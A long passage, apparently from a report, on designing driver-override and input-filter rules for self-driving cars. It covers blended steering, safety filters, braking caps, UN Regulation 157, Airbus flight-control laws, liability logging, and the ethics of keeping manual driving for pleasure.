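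Averaging the person's steering with the driving system's can turn two good inputs into a bad one. If the person steers left around an obstacle while the system steers right, weighting them equally sends the car straight into it. Blending works best when both inputs would take the car along roughly the same path and differ in details, such as how far to keep from a parked truck.

The experiment by George and colleagues, described earlier, is evidence for blending when the car is wrong. Drivers corrected the car better in the shared mode than in the threshold mode, where a push switched the automation's steering off. The modes differed by 1.33 standard deviations for reaction time, 0.57 for peak force on the wheel and 0.35 for the shortest time to collision. There was no clear difference in how smoothly the car moved or how hard the driver and the automation pushed against each other.

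Some of the difference in reaction time may come from how the researchers measured it. In the shared mode, they counted a reaction from the moment the driver and the automation began to push against each other, and in the threshold mode from the moment the driver gained control. A driver who was already correcting the car could therefore register a reaction sooner in the shared mode.

Blending also affects how people feel about the car. The harder the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the drivers felt that the car understood their intentions. Afterwards, they said that resistance to their steering reduced their sense of control. A car that blends a panicked input will resist a passenger who is already frightened, and the passenger may pull harder in response.

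The car was wrong in every automated trial, so the experiment doesn't show what blending does when the car is right and the person is about to hit somebody.

### The closest safe command

A cap lets part of an input through. A fixed cap, such as a maximum steering angle at each speed, is simple to build and test, but it takes no account of what is on the road. The usual research design calculates the cap afresh many times a second. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, write it as:

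minimise |u − u_human|² over all u in U, subject to Q(x, u) ≥ γ × V(x)

In words, the car carries out the command closest to the person's among those that keep it safe. The parts are as follows:

- u_human is what the person asks for, written as three numbers for steering, accelerator and brake.
- u is the command the car will carry out, and U is the set of commands it can physically carry out.
- |u − u_human|² is the squared distance between the two, so the filter changes the person's command as little as it can. If the command is already safe, the distance is zero and the filter does nothing.
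- x is the present situation, meaning the car's speed and position and everything its sensors report nearby.
- V(x) is the smallest margin the car will have from now on if it drives as well as possible. The margin is the distance to the nearest vehicle or to the edge of the road. If V(x) is below zero, the car can no longer avoid a crash.
- Q(x, u) is the same margin if the car first carries out u for an instant and then drives as well as possible.
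- γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1 that sets how fast the margin may shrink. If the margin is 4 metres and γ is 0.9, the next command must leave at least 3.6 metres.

Suppose that steering runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), the person asks for 0.8, and any value above 0.3 would eventually make the car hit a cyclist. The filter steers at 0.3. If only leftward commands were safe, the same formula would steer left, which amounts to refusing the person's input.

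With a low γ, the system leaves the person's input alone until the last moment and then corrects it abruptly. A high γ makes the correction earlier and gentler, but it interferes with more inputs that would have turned out fine. The designer also has to decide how to weigh the three controls, because the formula gives a change of 0.1 in steering the same weight as a change of 0.1 in braking, and a passenger might not consider them equal.

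Oh and colleagues tested the filter on 83 people, who drove round the Silverstone circuit in a racing simulator with one other car on the track. One group had the smooth filter, another had a last-resort filter that did nothing until V(x) reached zero and then took over completely, and a third had no filter. The smooth filter improved safety and satisfaction compared with no filter, without making drivers feel less in control. It was at least as safe as the last-resort filter, and drivers felt more comfortable and more in control with it.

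These drivers often made the mistake themselves, so the study covers the case that George and colleagues left out. But the filter took its data about the track and the other car from the game itself, so the data contained no perception errors. On a real street, x would include the driving system's mistakes. The researchers trained a neural network for more than three weeks to learn the function Q, and they accept that any safety guarantee depends on the network having learned it correctly.

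### A hard press on the brake at 30 m/s

Braking illustrates the benefits and drawbacks of capping an occupant's input. In this illustrative case, a self-driving car is travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) with another car 30 metres behind at the same speed. The self-driving car's occupant panics and brakes. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s².

| Braking the filter allows | Car behind | Distance to stop |
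|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² (the full press) | Hits the self-driving car after 3.1 seconds | 56 m, if nothing hits it |
| 5 m/s² | Comes within about 10 m | 90 m |
| 3.5 m/s² | Comes within about 22 m | 129 m |

Either cap prevents the collision that the full press can cause. In that collision, the rear car is still travelling at about 18.5 m/s and the front car at about 4.9 m/s, so it hits at a relative speed of 13.6 m/s, or 30 mph.

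But if the occupant braked because of an obstacle the car had failed to detect, the 3.5 m/s² cap adds about 72 metres to the stopping distance. If the obstacle is 60 metres ahead, the full press would stop the car 4 metres short of it, although the rear impact might push the car into it at a lower speed. With the 3.5 m/s² cap, the car would hit the obstacle at about 22 m/s, and with the 5 m/s² cap at about 17 m/s.

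In this example, the car can brake at up to about 5.7 m/s² without being hit from behind. A filter that calculated the limit from the actual gap would therefore allow much harder braking than one with a fixed cap of 3.5 m/s², and it would not limit the brake at all if nobody were behind. This is a strong argument for calculating the cap, provided the car can measure the gap behind it reliably.

A designer can also work out how likely a real obstacle must be before the cap does more harm than the full press. If the harm of a crash rises with the square of the impact speed, the full press causes 13.6², or about 186, units of harm whether or not there is an obstacle. The 3.5 m/s² cap causes no harm if there is no obstacle and about 480 units if there is one. On average, the cap does less harm as long as the chance of a real obstacle is below 186/480, or 39%. For the 5 m/s² cap, the limit is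 62%.

If the obstacle is a pedestrian and society counts that crash ten times as heavily, the limits fall to about 4% and 6%. The calculation leaves out the push from behind, and including it would make the full press look somewhat worse. In the hypothetical fleet, about 0.3% of the grabs without an alarm from the monitor were justified, compared with 31% of those with one. If brake presses followed the same pattern, the car should cap them when the monitor raises no alarm and obey them in full when it does, since the obstacle might be a person.

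### Refusing an input under Regulation 157

Refusing the input outright is the strongest method, and Regulation 157 allows it in some circumstances. The version in force since January 2023 sets out separately how each input affects the system.

| Driver's input | Effect |
|---|---|
| Steering | Must override the system's steering once it passes a "reasonable threshold" of force and duration, which varies with the driver's attentiveness. If the driver is holding the wheel, the system switches off |
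| Braking harder than the system, or holding the car at a standstill | Must override the system's control of speed. If the driver is holding the wheel, the system switches off |
| Accelerating | May override the system's control of speed, as long as the system still meets the regulation. If the driver is holding the wheel, the system switches off |
| Any press on the brake or accelerator above a threshold | The car must at once ask the driver to take over |
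| Using the indicator, above a threshold | The car must ask the driver to take over |

Paragraph 6.3.6 makes an exception to the first three rows. The system may reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's input on any control if it "has detected an imminent collision risk due to this driver input". The regulation defines an imminent collision risk as a situation in which braking at less than 5 m/s² can't avoid a collision with another road user or an obstacle.

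Two other paragraphs affect when a person gets control. The car may delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the imminent risk has gone. The maker may also use different strategies for overriding and switching off after a severe failure of the system or the car. It has to declare these strategies, and independent testers assess them.

Because the exception uses the word "may", a car that obeys every driver also complies. The word "detected" makes the permission depend on what the system has registered, even if nothing is there. In the phantom-obstacle swerve, the exception would therefore let the car override the driver's pull to the right, which would steer it towards a cyclist who exists only in the car's data.

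The definition also fits rear impacts badly. In the braking example, braking at less than 5 m/s² would avoid the collision, so read literally, the definition means the full press creates no imminent risk and the car must carry it out. The drafters probably had an obstacle ahead in mind. A maker who wants to cap braking in a Level 3 car should ask the approval authority how it interprets the paragraph.

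The regulation applies only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. It therefore does not cover the oncoming van or the cyclist behind the truck, which are the hardest cases for a filter.

The introduction to UN R157 says the driver can override the system "at any time", which is hard to reconcile with paragraph 6.3.6. GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, reports in *UN R157* (2026) that Britain proposed in May 2026 to change "override" to "deactivate" in the introduction, and that the proposal was under formal review. Deactivating is a separate act with its own safeguards, so the new wording would be a weaker guarantee for drivers.

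The United Nations has notified countries of several sets of amendments since 2023, the latest in 2026. GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the set that regulators adopted in June 2025 covers lane changes and the system's status after the engine starts, and mentions no change to the rules on driver input. A maker should still check paragraph 6.3 in the latest consolidated text. The UN's draft regulation on driving systems, described earlier, will be the relevant text for automated driving beyond motorway lane-keeping. The Secretary-General received it on 28 July, and it will count as adopted unless countries object within six months of the notification (United Nations, 2026).

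### Rules for a healthy, doubtful or failed car

The right way to limit a panicked input depends on how reliable the car's own systems are. The table below proposes a rule for each input in each of three states of the car. A car is healthy if it has found no fault and its separate monitor agrees with the driving system. It is doubtful if the monitor disagrees or the driving system has low confidence in what it has detected. It has failed if the main driving system has stopped working.

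| | Healthy | Doubtful | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brake** | Obey, up to the hardest braking that the car behind can cope with | Obey in full | Obey in full, through a separate circuit |
| **Steer** | Blend small corrections; refuse to steer into something that two kinds of sensor detect | Obey an attentive person in the driver's seat, except into something that an independent sensor detects | Obey a person in the driver's seat who is holding the wheel, and keep braking |
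| **Accelerate** | Obey, unless two kinds of sensor detect something ahead | Allow a slow crawl | Refuse until the car has stopped, then allow a slow crawl |

**Braking.** The example above supports capping braking in a healthy car, since very few presses would be justified and a rear impact at 30 mph can injure people in both cars. But a car that has missed a pedestrian has no evidence of its mistake and still counts as healthy. A cap of 5 m/s² would then add 34 metres to its stopping distance.

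When the monitor flags that the car's perception may be unreliable, the chance that the occupant has seen a real hazard is high enough to justify full braking. But the flag may only reflect a dirty camera, and braking hard risks a collision with a car known to be behind. If the monitor raises such flags every few miles, the cap on occupant braking will rarely apply.

A car whose main system has failed has no reliable basis for limiting a passenger's braking, so it should brake as commanded. A backup system may still be steering the car clear of an intersection, as Cruise's did in one of its degraded states, and the passenger's braking would then stop the car in the middle. That is usually less harmful than the car failing to stop when the passenger brakes.

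When a self-driving car is working properly, refusing steering input can stop a panicked passenger from steering into a cyclist. The 2018 Waymo crash with a motorcyclist is an example of a harmful input, if the company's simulation was right. But the car might also refuse a safe input because it detects an obstacle that isn't there. Requiring two kinds of sensor, such as a camera and radar, to detect the obstacle before the car refuses reduces that risk, but the car will then obey a panicked pull towards a cyclist whom only the camera has detected. In California, refusing steering input may be illegal in a car with an operator, who must be able to take control through the wheel.

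When the car's confidence is low, its planned path may be based on an error, and an attentive driver has an independent view of the road. But glare, fog and heavy rain cause many of these cases, and they make it hard for people to see too. The driver may see no better than the car and will also react more slowly.

If a self-driving car fails, the person at the wheel may be the only one who can steer around an obstacle. But a startled driver often steers badly, and a car that brakes in its lane may do better if nobody touches the wheel. If the car keeps braking while the person steers, each second of bad steering does less damage. Passengers elsewhere in the car should never be able to steer.

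The case for refusing a driver's input is strongest for acceleration, because the person may have meant to brake. Regulation 157 also gives this input the least weight, since accelerating "may" override the system while braking "shall". But accelerating is correct when the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there (phantom braking) and a truck is close behind. The requirement for two kinds of sensor allows the driver to accelerate in that case.

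Limiting the car to a crawl lets a person move it off a rail crossing or away from an attacker when its software is uncertain, and pressing the control by mistake at that speed seldom does much harm. But a crawl may be too slow, since a car moving at 2 m/s takes seven or eight seconds to clear 15 metres of crossing.

A failed car can't detect what is ahead, and its brakes may be weak as well, so it should block any attempt to speed up while it is moving. That could strand a competent driver whose wheel and pedals still work. In a dual-mode car, the driver could switch to manual driving once the car had stopped, though that would mean stopping somewhere inconvenient.

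The table works best for slow misreadings. A car that drives into roadworks at an ordinary speed still counts as healthy, but an occupant who brakes will slow it and can stop it. The table works worst when a fast misreading fools every sensor, because the car then blocks the steering that would have saved it.

Only the first row applies to a car without a wheel or pedals, and a button would replace the brake pedal. In a car with a brake pedal, the American brake standard may rule out the cap.

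### How Airbus limits its pilots

Airbus airliners from the A320 onwards already adjust how much control the pilot has according to the state of the aircraft. The pilot's stick sends commands to computers, which in normal conditions prevent the aircraft from banking past 67 degrees, exceeding 2.5 g with the flaps retracted, or slowing down until it stalls. A pilot who suddenly has to climb over a mountain can pull the stick all the way back and get close to the steepest climb the aircraft can safely make. A car's filter should likewise make a crude emergency input useful.

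Airbus calls this set of rules normal law. It depends on data about airspeed and the angle at which the wing meets the air. When too much of that data fails or disagrees, the computers give the pilots more authority by changing to alternate law, which keeps the limit on g but drops the firm protection against stalling. After further failures they change to direct law, in which the control surfaces follow the stick without these limits.

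Qantas Flight 72 exposed the gap in this scheme, because the computers had accepted false data as good. A car acting on a misreading likewise has no evidence that it should loosen its limits.

Automatic limits on a pilot's inputs can be lost when they are needed, as happened on Air France Flight 447. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of the Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the controls switched from normal law, in which the computers would have prevented a stall, to alternate law, in which they did not. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board. The speed readings had come back within about a minute, but the controls stayed in alternate law.

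Loosening the limits gave a startled airline pilot full authority when he was least able to use it, despite his training. A car's passengers may have no training at all, so a car should not hand over full control when its data fail. The failed car in the table therefore keeps braking while the person steers. A car could also restore its limits once its sensors agree again, but it would need good evidence that they had recovered.

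On the Boeing 777, a pilot can exceed the bank limit by pushing harder on the controls. That is sensible for professionals who know what the extra force means. In a car, a panicking passenger would exceed such a force threshold without intending to override the limit.

### Relying on the sensors in doubt

The phantom-obstacle swerve remains the main objection to any input filter. If x is wrong, V and Q are wrong too, and the filter picks the closest command that would be safe in a scene that doesn't exist. This problem gets worse as the filter gets better at enforcing its limits.

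Giving the filter its own sensors helps for the same reasons it helps any monitor, and the filter can also use them differently from the driving system. The driving system has to act on weak evidence, because it should swerve for something that is only probably a cyclist. The filter can require stronger evidence before it refuses a person's input. In the phantom-obstacle swerve, the camera reports a cyclist and the radar finds nothing, so the driving system swerves, but the filter lets the person steer back to the right. If the cyclist is real, both sensors normally detect the bicycle and the filter refuses the input.

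This arrangement fails when the radar misses a real cyclist, because the car then does not limit the panicked pull. It also fails if one cause misleads both sensors. But a single faulty sensor can no longer both start a dangerous manoeuvre and prevent the occupant from correcting it, the combination that made the 737 MAX so hard to save.

A simpler safeguard is to limit how long the filter can block an input. It could block the input for a second or two, then let it through if the person is in the driver's seat, looking at the road and still applying it. By then many panicked interventions would be over, because the car would have finished its manoeuvre and the passenger could see that nothing was wrong. The delay would be too long in a two-second emergency, but the limit would help when the car stays in a lane it has wrongly classified as clear and the obstruction is still some way off.

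### Blame for a refused input

A filter can also cause a driver to be blamed for a crash they tried to prevent. Suppose a driver steers away from an obstacle, but the car weakens the input and hits something. Because the wheel was turned and someone was in the driver's seat, investigators may conclude that the driver took over and steered badly.

Under Regulation 157, a steering input that the system suppresses doesn't switch the system off, so the occupant has a good starting point for arguing that the system was still driving. Responsibility is less clear when the system only reduces the input. The regulation defines an override as an input that has priority while the system is still active, so the person and the system are briefly both driving. A law such as Britain's, which makes a person who takes the wheel unprompted liable as the driver, would need to settle whether someone who got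 half of the steering they asked for had taken the wheel.

The car's log might provide little evidence of what happened. Regulation 157 requires the car to record each "reduction or suppression of driver input", along with the reason, the date, the time to within a second and the software version. These entries prove that the car interfered, but they don't show how hard the person pulled the steering wheel, which way, or how much of the pull the car let through. The recorded time is also imprecise for a crash, where a second is a long time. The car may also overwrite the oldest entries when its storage fills up.

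A maker could settle most of these disputes by also recording the person's command, the command the car carried out, and the object the filter was avoiding. Oh and colleagues already use the difference between the two commands to measure how much control their drivers kept. The maker could use the same record to count how often its filter overrode a person who turned out to be right. A regulator would probably have to require the record, since it could be used against the maker in court.

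The occupant also needs to know at the time that the car has refused an input. Regulation 157 requires the car to signal an emergency manoeuvre but not a refused input. Oh and colleagues showed drivers arrows on the screen, whose length indicated how much the filter had changed each input. A passenger won't read arrows during a swerve, but a short spoken message afterwards, such as "I held the steering because of a cyclist on the right", would explain what happened. A passenger who could see that there was no cyclist would then know to end the trip.

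## Keeping manual driving for pleasure

Someone who wants to drive for pleasure can ask while the road is quiet, rather than overruling the car in an emergency, and the car can take a minute to respond. In that minute it can confirm that the person has a licence, test their breath for alcohol, check that they are watching the road and pick a straight stretch for the handover. If a check fails, the driving system keeps driving and nobody is worse off. A frightened pull on the wheel leaves no time for these checks, so an input filter has to interpret it with very little information.

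People disagree about whether anyone should drive for fun among other road users when the car would crash less often. Keeping a steering wheel for pleasure driving also means the owner can grab it in a panic when the car swerves while driving itself.

### Reasons for keeping the wheel

The best-known defence of driving is *Why We Drive* (2020) by the philosopher Matthew Crawford. He describes driving as one of the few everyday activities in which adults use a skill, answer for their own mistakes and cooperate with strangers without anyone directing them. He worries that self-driving cars would make people passengers in a system that technology companies own and run for their own purposes. Fewer crashes would not resolve this complaint, which is mostly about what happens to people who no longer do anything demanding for themselves.

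Opponents of manual driving accept that people would lose something if it were banned. Sparrow and Howard (2017) argue for a ban in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, but they describe the car as an extension of the driver, and driving as a way for people to exercise agency and express their personality. People who drive regularly would also keep more of the skill they need to intervene well, though it isn't clear how much driving that takes.

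The argument from liberty usually starts with John Stuart Mill, who held that the state may restrict what people do only to prevent harm to others. Libertarian defenders of driving add that a sober, careful driver violates nobody's rights, so the state may not force that driver to use a driving system. In Germany this argument might have legal force. CleanTechnica's *The German Constitution May Protect A Right To Human Driving* (2020) reports the views of a former judge, who acknowledged that German law on the subject still needed much development.

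### The drunk robot

Sparrow and Howard accept that people may risk their own lives, but think the right to risk other people's is much weaker. The public puts up with some danger from drivers because it values travel, but it resents danger that travel doesn't require, which is why laws against drunk driving are popular. Once a driving system endangers others less than a person does, anyone who takes the wheel adds that kind of danger and becomes "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot".

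The comparison is closer than it sounds. In the IIHS figures, human drivers crashed about 3.2 times as often per mile as Waymo's cars. NHTSA puts the crash risk of a driver at the usual US alcohol limit at about four times that of a sober one. (The human crash rate includes drunk drivers, so the gap between Waymo and sober drivers is presumably narrower.)

Sparrow and Howard expect lawsuits to push legislators towards a ban on manual driving. Someone injured by a manual driver could sue the driver for negligence, using the record of the car's own driving system as evidence, or sue the maker, arguing that an optional steering wheel is a design defect. The maker of a dual-mode car has reason to fear a design-defect suit even where manual driving stays legal. Some in the industry expected a ban early on. In 2015 Elon Musk called a car with a human driver a "two-ton death machine", a remark that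 Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Should we expect a ban on human drivers* (2015) discusses.

Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, also conclude that manual cars should leave regular traffic once self-driving cars are significantly safer. They use a thought experiment to reject the idea that people tolerate dangerous traffic because each driver's risk to others is too small to matter. They argue that people accept risks of this size only if they get something in return. Almost everyone benefits from car travel today, but a pedestrian gets nothing from a stranger's enjoyment of driving. Müller and Gogoll also offer car enthusiasts a compromise, and they set aside whether a person should be able to take control in an emergency.

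In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey (2024) turn the drunk-driving comparison into a general rule. If a person has two equally available ways to reach a goal, and they are about equally effective and burdensome, the person must avoid the one that is significantly more dangerous to others. They think the ban on drunk driving supports a stricter version, under which people must make a modest sacrifice to use the safer way, such as arranging a lift home. On this view, giving up the pleasure of driving is a modest sacrifice, as giving up the pleasure of drinking is. They would treat even a 5 or 10% higher risk of death or serious injury as significant.

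The rule applies only when self-driving cars are as easy to get as ordinary ones, cost about the same, work as well and are safer for others. Bhargava and Berkey also consider only Level 5 cars, which can drive anywhere. Real self-driving cars are mature only within their operating domains, so the argument would apply to city streets years before it applied to mountain roads, where many people go to enjoy driving.

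### Does a safer option make the old risk wrong?

At the IIHS rates, someone who drives 1,000 miles a year for pleasure would have 0.0028 more crashes a year than a Waymo covering the same distance, or one extra crash in about 360 years. A million such drivers would have about 2,800 extra crashes a year. At the rates Waymo reports for serious crashes, they would also have about 200 more crashes a year that kill or seriously injure someone. The risk looks trivial to each driver but much less so to a legislator. These numbers are only a rough guide to the danger for other people, because the rates describe average drivers on city streets and some of the victims would be the drivers themselves.

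People impose small, avoidable risks on each other all the time. A cyclist who rides for exercise could use a machine at home, but few of us think they wrong the pedestrians they might hit. Libertarian critics of a ban apply this point to driving with no destination. Today's pleasure driver could stay at home, so the whole risk of the trip is avoidable, which is 4.06 crashes per million miles at the IIHS rate. A commuter who steers a car that could have driven itself adds only 2.78, the difference between the manual and self-driving rates. So if the pleasure driver wrongs no one, the commuter doesn't either.

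Bhargava and Berkey accept the comparison but draw the opposite conclusion, that driving on public roads purely for pleasure is often wrong already. The dispute therefore depends on whether a Sunday drive is acceptable. Most people see nothing wrong with it, which counts against the rule, although most people once saw little wrong with driving after drinking.

Mature self-driving cars change little for people who drive purely for pleasure. The cars can't replace the enjoyment of steering, and these drivers could always have avoided the risk by staying at home. Commuters, however, lose the excuse that somebody has to drive.

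Engineers who judge whether a risk is acceptable normally treat a safer alternative as one consideration among several. Dakota Digital Academy's *When Safer Than Average Human Drivers* also lists informed consent, whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether the benefits outweigh it, and whether risks and benefits are shared fairly. Driving for pleasure does badly on consent and fairness even if no safer car exists, because pedestrians bear some of the risk without agreeing to it or sharing the pleasure. But the article also says that the claim that people have a duty to use self-driving cars is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence.

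A safer option seems to make an old risk harder to justify, but doesn't by itself make that risk wrong. How much justification a driver needs depends on how large the extra risk is, who bears it and what the driver would lose by giving up manual driving. A designer can't do much about that loss, but can greatly reduce the extra risk.

### Motorcycles, old cars and fast driving

Bhargava and Berkey's rule covers only danger to others, so it doesn't forbid motorcycling just because a car would be safer for the rider. The law professor Michael Dorf made a similar distinction in Justia Verdict (2016). He could at least understand the argument for letting adults ride motorcycles without helmets, because they mostly endanger themselves, though a rider who dies may leave orphans whom the state has to support. He thought the case for eventually banning ordinary cars was especially strong by comparison.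 A motorcycle can still kill a pedestrian, but it weighs far less than a car, and no self-driving machine offers the same trip. A consistent rule would probably restrict motorcycles less than manual cars.

Under the rule, whether someone may drive an old car depends on their finances. Someone who can't afford a self-driving car may keep driving the old one, because replacing it would cost more than a modest amount. A collector who owns both and takes out a 1965 convertible doesn't have that excuse. But if the collector drives 300 miles a year and a commuter who can't afford to replace an old car drives 12,000, the collector does less harm.

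Fast driving is the hardest case for anyone who wants to ban manual driving and nothing else. Sparrow and Howard concede that the law tolerates much more risk than there would be under, for example, a lower speed limit. They think the public has never demanded speed limiters, which would save many lives, because people see a limiter as taking something away from the car and a driving system as adding something. That may predict how people will vote, but it doesn't show why it is acceptable to travel at 70 mph, when 65 would be safer for everyone else, but unacceptable to drive manually. If imposing small avoidable risks were always wrong, self-driving cars would have to slow down too.

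### Ways to allow it

Governments and insurers have several ways to let people drive for pleasure, and they distribute the danger differently.

| Arrangement | Who bears the extra risk | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Closed tracks | People who chose to be there | Ordinary roads, and spontaneous or cheap driving |
| Permitted roads or hours | Residents, cyclists and others on those roads | Driving wherever and whenever one likes |
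| Extra licensing | Everyone on the road, from fewer and better drivers | Access for people without the time or money to qualify |
| Insurance pricing | Everyone on the road, with money for victims afterwards | Access for poorer drivers |
| Manual driving while the car prevents collisions | Everyone on the road, from the crashes the car fails to prevent | Some of the feeling of control, and driving at the limit |

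Nearly everyone in the debate accepts manual driving on tracks and private roads. Driving on a track preserves the skill that Crawford values but not the cooperation, because drivers there don't practise giving way to strangers.

Many US states issue plates that limit antique cars to shows, parades and occasional outings, which is a precedent for allowing manual driving only on certain roads. A town could open a hill road to manual driving on Sunday mornings, and driving systems could route their passengers round it, though people who live on the hill could not avoid it. Confining manual driving to a few places would also recover some of the benefits that Sparrow and Howard expect from roads without human drivers, such as cars that travel closer together and junctions without traffic lights.

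Europe already licenses motorcyclists in stages, by engine power. A similar licence for manual driving could remove a disproportionate share of the danger by excluding relatively few drivers, because, as Sparrow and Howard note, a small group of young or reckless drivers causes most road deaths. But a driving test measures skill better than recklessness, so the licence should be easy to revoke as well as hard to get. A sobriety check built into the car would also help, since alcohol-impaired driving accounted for 28% of US road deaths in 2016.

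Sparrow and Howard predict that insurers will charge less to owners who give up the option of driving. Keeping it might not cost much. For illustration, if each extra crash cost other people $50,000 on average, the fair surcharge for 1,000 miles would be about $140, which would hardly deter anyone who could afford a car with both manual and self-driving modes. Insurance makes drivers pay for harm without preventing much of it. Müller and Gogoll note a related principle on German motorways, where many stretches have no speed limit but a driver whose excessive speed was a major factor in a crash can still be liable.

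Of the options that leave people on ordinary roads, letting the car prevent collisions reduces the danger most. An input filter like the one Oh and colleagues tested would run for the whole drive. *Driving Hotzenplotz* (2017) describes a highway interface that similarly aims to combine the autonomy of manual driving with the safety of automation. To bring a human driver within 10% of Waymo's crash rate, a filter would have to prevent about 95% of the crashes that driver would have in excess of Waymo's. No published test shows a filter doing that on real streets. A filter also weakens part of Crawford's case, because people are no longer responsible for mistakes that the car corrects.

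The worst arrangement is a law against manually driving any car that can drive itself, which Sparrow and Howard consider plausible. Enthusiasts would keep old cars, which have no collision prevention or sobriety check. Bhargava and Berkey prefer tax credits for self-driving cars, extra taxes on ordinary ones and buybacks, followed by a ban on selling new ordinary cars for use on public roads. They also think it is wrong to use a dual-mode car's manual mode on a public road, though it may be acceptable on a track. On public roads, requiring a licence and collision prevention seems better than any of these bans, at least until someone measures how many crashes remain.

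### Whether people want a wheel

The surveys that asked most directly about controls are old. In 2016 Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak of the University of Michigan asked 618 licensed American drivers whether a completely self-driving car should have a steering wheel and pedals, or some other controls, so a driver could take over if desired. In all, 94.5% wanted them. In 2015 Miltos Kyriakidis and colleagues published an internet survey of 5,000 people in 109 countries. On average, respondents rated manual driving as the most enjoyable way to drive, but a third expected fully automated driving to be highly enjoyable.

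The Michigan question doesn't separate people who want to drive for pleasure from people who want to take over when something frightens them. Carmakers need to know which group buyers are in, because a folding wheel satisfies only the first. Both surveys also predate the spread of robotaxis, and people who ride in them often may feel differently about having a wheel. Asking buyers how much extra they would pay for a wheel would be more informative than asking whether they want one.

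### A wheel within reach

A wheel for pleasure can be in one of three conditions while the driving system is driving.

| Condition of the wheel | Panicked grab | Genuine failure |
|---|---|---|
| In place and connected | Steers the car, unless a filter intervenes | Lets the person steer |
| In place but disconnected | Does nothing, so the person may pull harder | Does nothing |
| Folded away | Impossible | Leaves the person without a wheel, as in a Zoox |

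Disconnecting the wheel requires steer-by-wire, in which electronic signals replace the steering column, as in Tesla's Cybertruck. Leaving a disconnected wheel in place is probably the worst choice, because a frightened person may grab it and become more frightened when it doesn't respond. If the wheel folds away, people can see that they aren't driving.

The Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, told NHTSA that manual controls could unfold only when needed but were "an absolute necessity" for emergencies (NHTSA, 2022). A wheel that took even three seconds to unfold would come too late if the car swerved towards an oncoming van. It would be useful after the car had stopped, for moving it off a rail crossing or letting a fire crew push it aside.

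Carmakers have promised folding wheels for years. In 2017 Volvo planned a self-driving XC90 with a wheel that would tuck away and come out again when the owner wanted to drive for pleasure, Just Auto reported. Samuelsson, its chief executive at the time, imagined owners working in the car in the morning and driving it on "a nice country road in the evening". Volvo aimed to introduce the self-driving system in 2020, but the car did not reach buyers on schedule. In August 2025 Tensor, a California company, announced a Level 4 car for private owners with a folding wheel and retracting pedals, and planned its first deliveries for the second half of 2026. The Level 3 cars already on sale by then kept an ordinary wheel in place because their drivers have to be ready to use it.

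American crash-protection rules already allow for cars whose driving controls can be stowed, meaning packed away where the driver can't use them. Under the rule NHTSA issued in 2022, the driver's seat becomes a passenger seat once the controls are stowed. Tesla asked NHTSA to account for controls that stay in place but are locked, and the agency left its definitions unchanged. Those definitions cover controls that an occupant could use, whether or not anyone is using them, so a seat with a locked wheel probably still counts as a driver's seat. According to Jones Day (2022), a maker whose controls fold away has to certify that the car meets all applicable standards in both modes, which adds to the cost of a design that already needs extra parts.

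To test its cost estimates, the agency assumed, rather than forecast, that a third of private buyers and a seventh of fleets would choose a dual-mode car over one without controls. That would be about 1.7 million of the 5.8 million sales in its 2050 scenario.

Children also complicate the design. In *Occupant Protection for Automated Driving Systems* (2020), NHTSA expects that children will one day sit in what is now the driver's seat, though it advises that under-13s ride in the back. If the wheel folds away, that seat needs the advanced air bags that protect front passengers. Akin Gump's *DOT Amends Safety Standards to Account for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that these give the same protection in the left front seat as in the right. If the wheel stays in place, a child there faces an air bag designed for an adult driver and can reach the steering. The car should therefore keep the controls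 folded or disconnected whenever its sensors detect a child in the seat, and its licence check should reject any request from a child to drive.

### Handing the car to the person

According to Volvo Cars' *Transitions in Automated Driving*, research has focused heavily on the "hot potato" handover, in which an unprepared driver suddenly has to deal with a critical situation. A planned handover can be much slower. A sensible sequence for a moving car would be:

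1. The person asks to drive by pressing a button or speaking. Touching the wheel doesn't count, or else a panicked grab would start the process.
2. The car looks for a suitable stretch of road. At 25 m/s (56 mph), a handover that takes 40 seconds uses a kilometre, which should contain no junctions or sharp bends.
3. The car checks the person's licence and breath, and tracks their eyes for 10 or 20 seconds. Hands on the wheel prove very little about readiness.
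4. The wheel and pedals unfold, the seat moves into position and the air bags switch to their settings for a driver. The controls have no effect yet.
5. The person and the car steer together. The person's share of the steering, the a in the blending formula, rises steadily from 0 to 1 over about ten seconds. If the person weaves or steers against the car, the share returns to 0.
6. The person confirms with a deliberate action, such as pulling two paddles at once. The car announces that they are driving and records the time.
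7. The filter stays strict for the first few minutes, because people steer less steadily just after the car has been steering for them.

Samuelsson argued in 2017 that carmakers should not split responsibility with drivers: "Either you are responsible or you are not." By that standard, the driving system should remain responsible until the confirmation, even while the person does most of the steering in the fifth step. Otherwise, the carmaker and the driver would blame each other for a crash during those ten seconds.

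The EU's rule that a dual-mode car may change modes only at a standstill avoids this problem. The car parks, and the person settles in and drives away, so only the checks on the person matter. This adds a minute or two to a country drive, so it would be a sensible default elsewhere. California's rule on operators may make it awkward there, because the state would have to decide whether a person sitting behind a folded wheel counts as an operator.

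Giving control back to the car is simpler, because the driving system is always ready inside its operating domain. The driver can ask the car to take over, and the car can take over unasked if its camera shows that the driver is falling asleep. But a wheel that folds while someone is still holding it could trap a hand or push a laptop into their chest. NHTSA left how the controls physically stow out of its 2022 rule, so the manufacturer has to decide how hard the wheel may push and when it must stop. If the wheel jams halfway, the car can still drive itself, but it should filter or disconnect the wheel's steering input until someone repairs it.

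## Testing an override design

A maker that has chosen an override, whether a stop button, a filtered brake or a folding wheel, has to show that the override prevents more harm than it causes. This requires measuring the inputs to the harm formula, which are the rate of genuine failures (f), the rate of panic interventions (p), and the chances that intervening averts a crash (s) or causes one (c). If the car has an input filter, the tester also needs to measure the filter's false acceptance rate and the share of justified overrides it lets through.

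No single test measures all of these. The four tests below are ordered so that only the last exposes the public, and each provides material for the next.

| Step | What it measures | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
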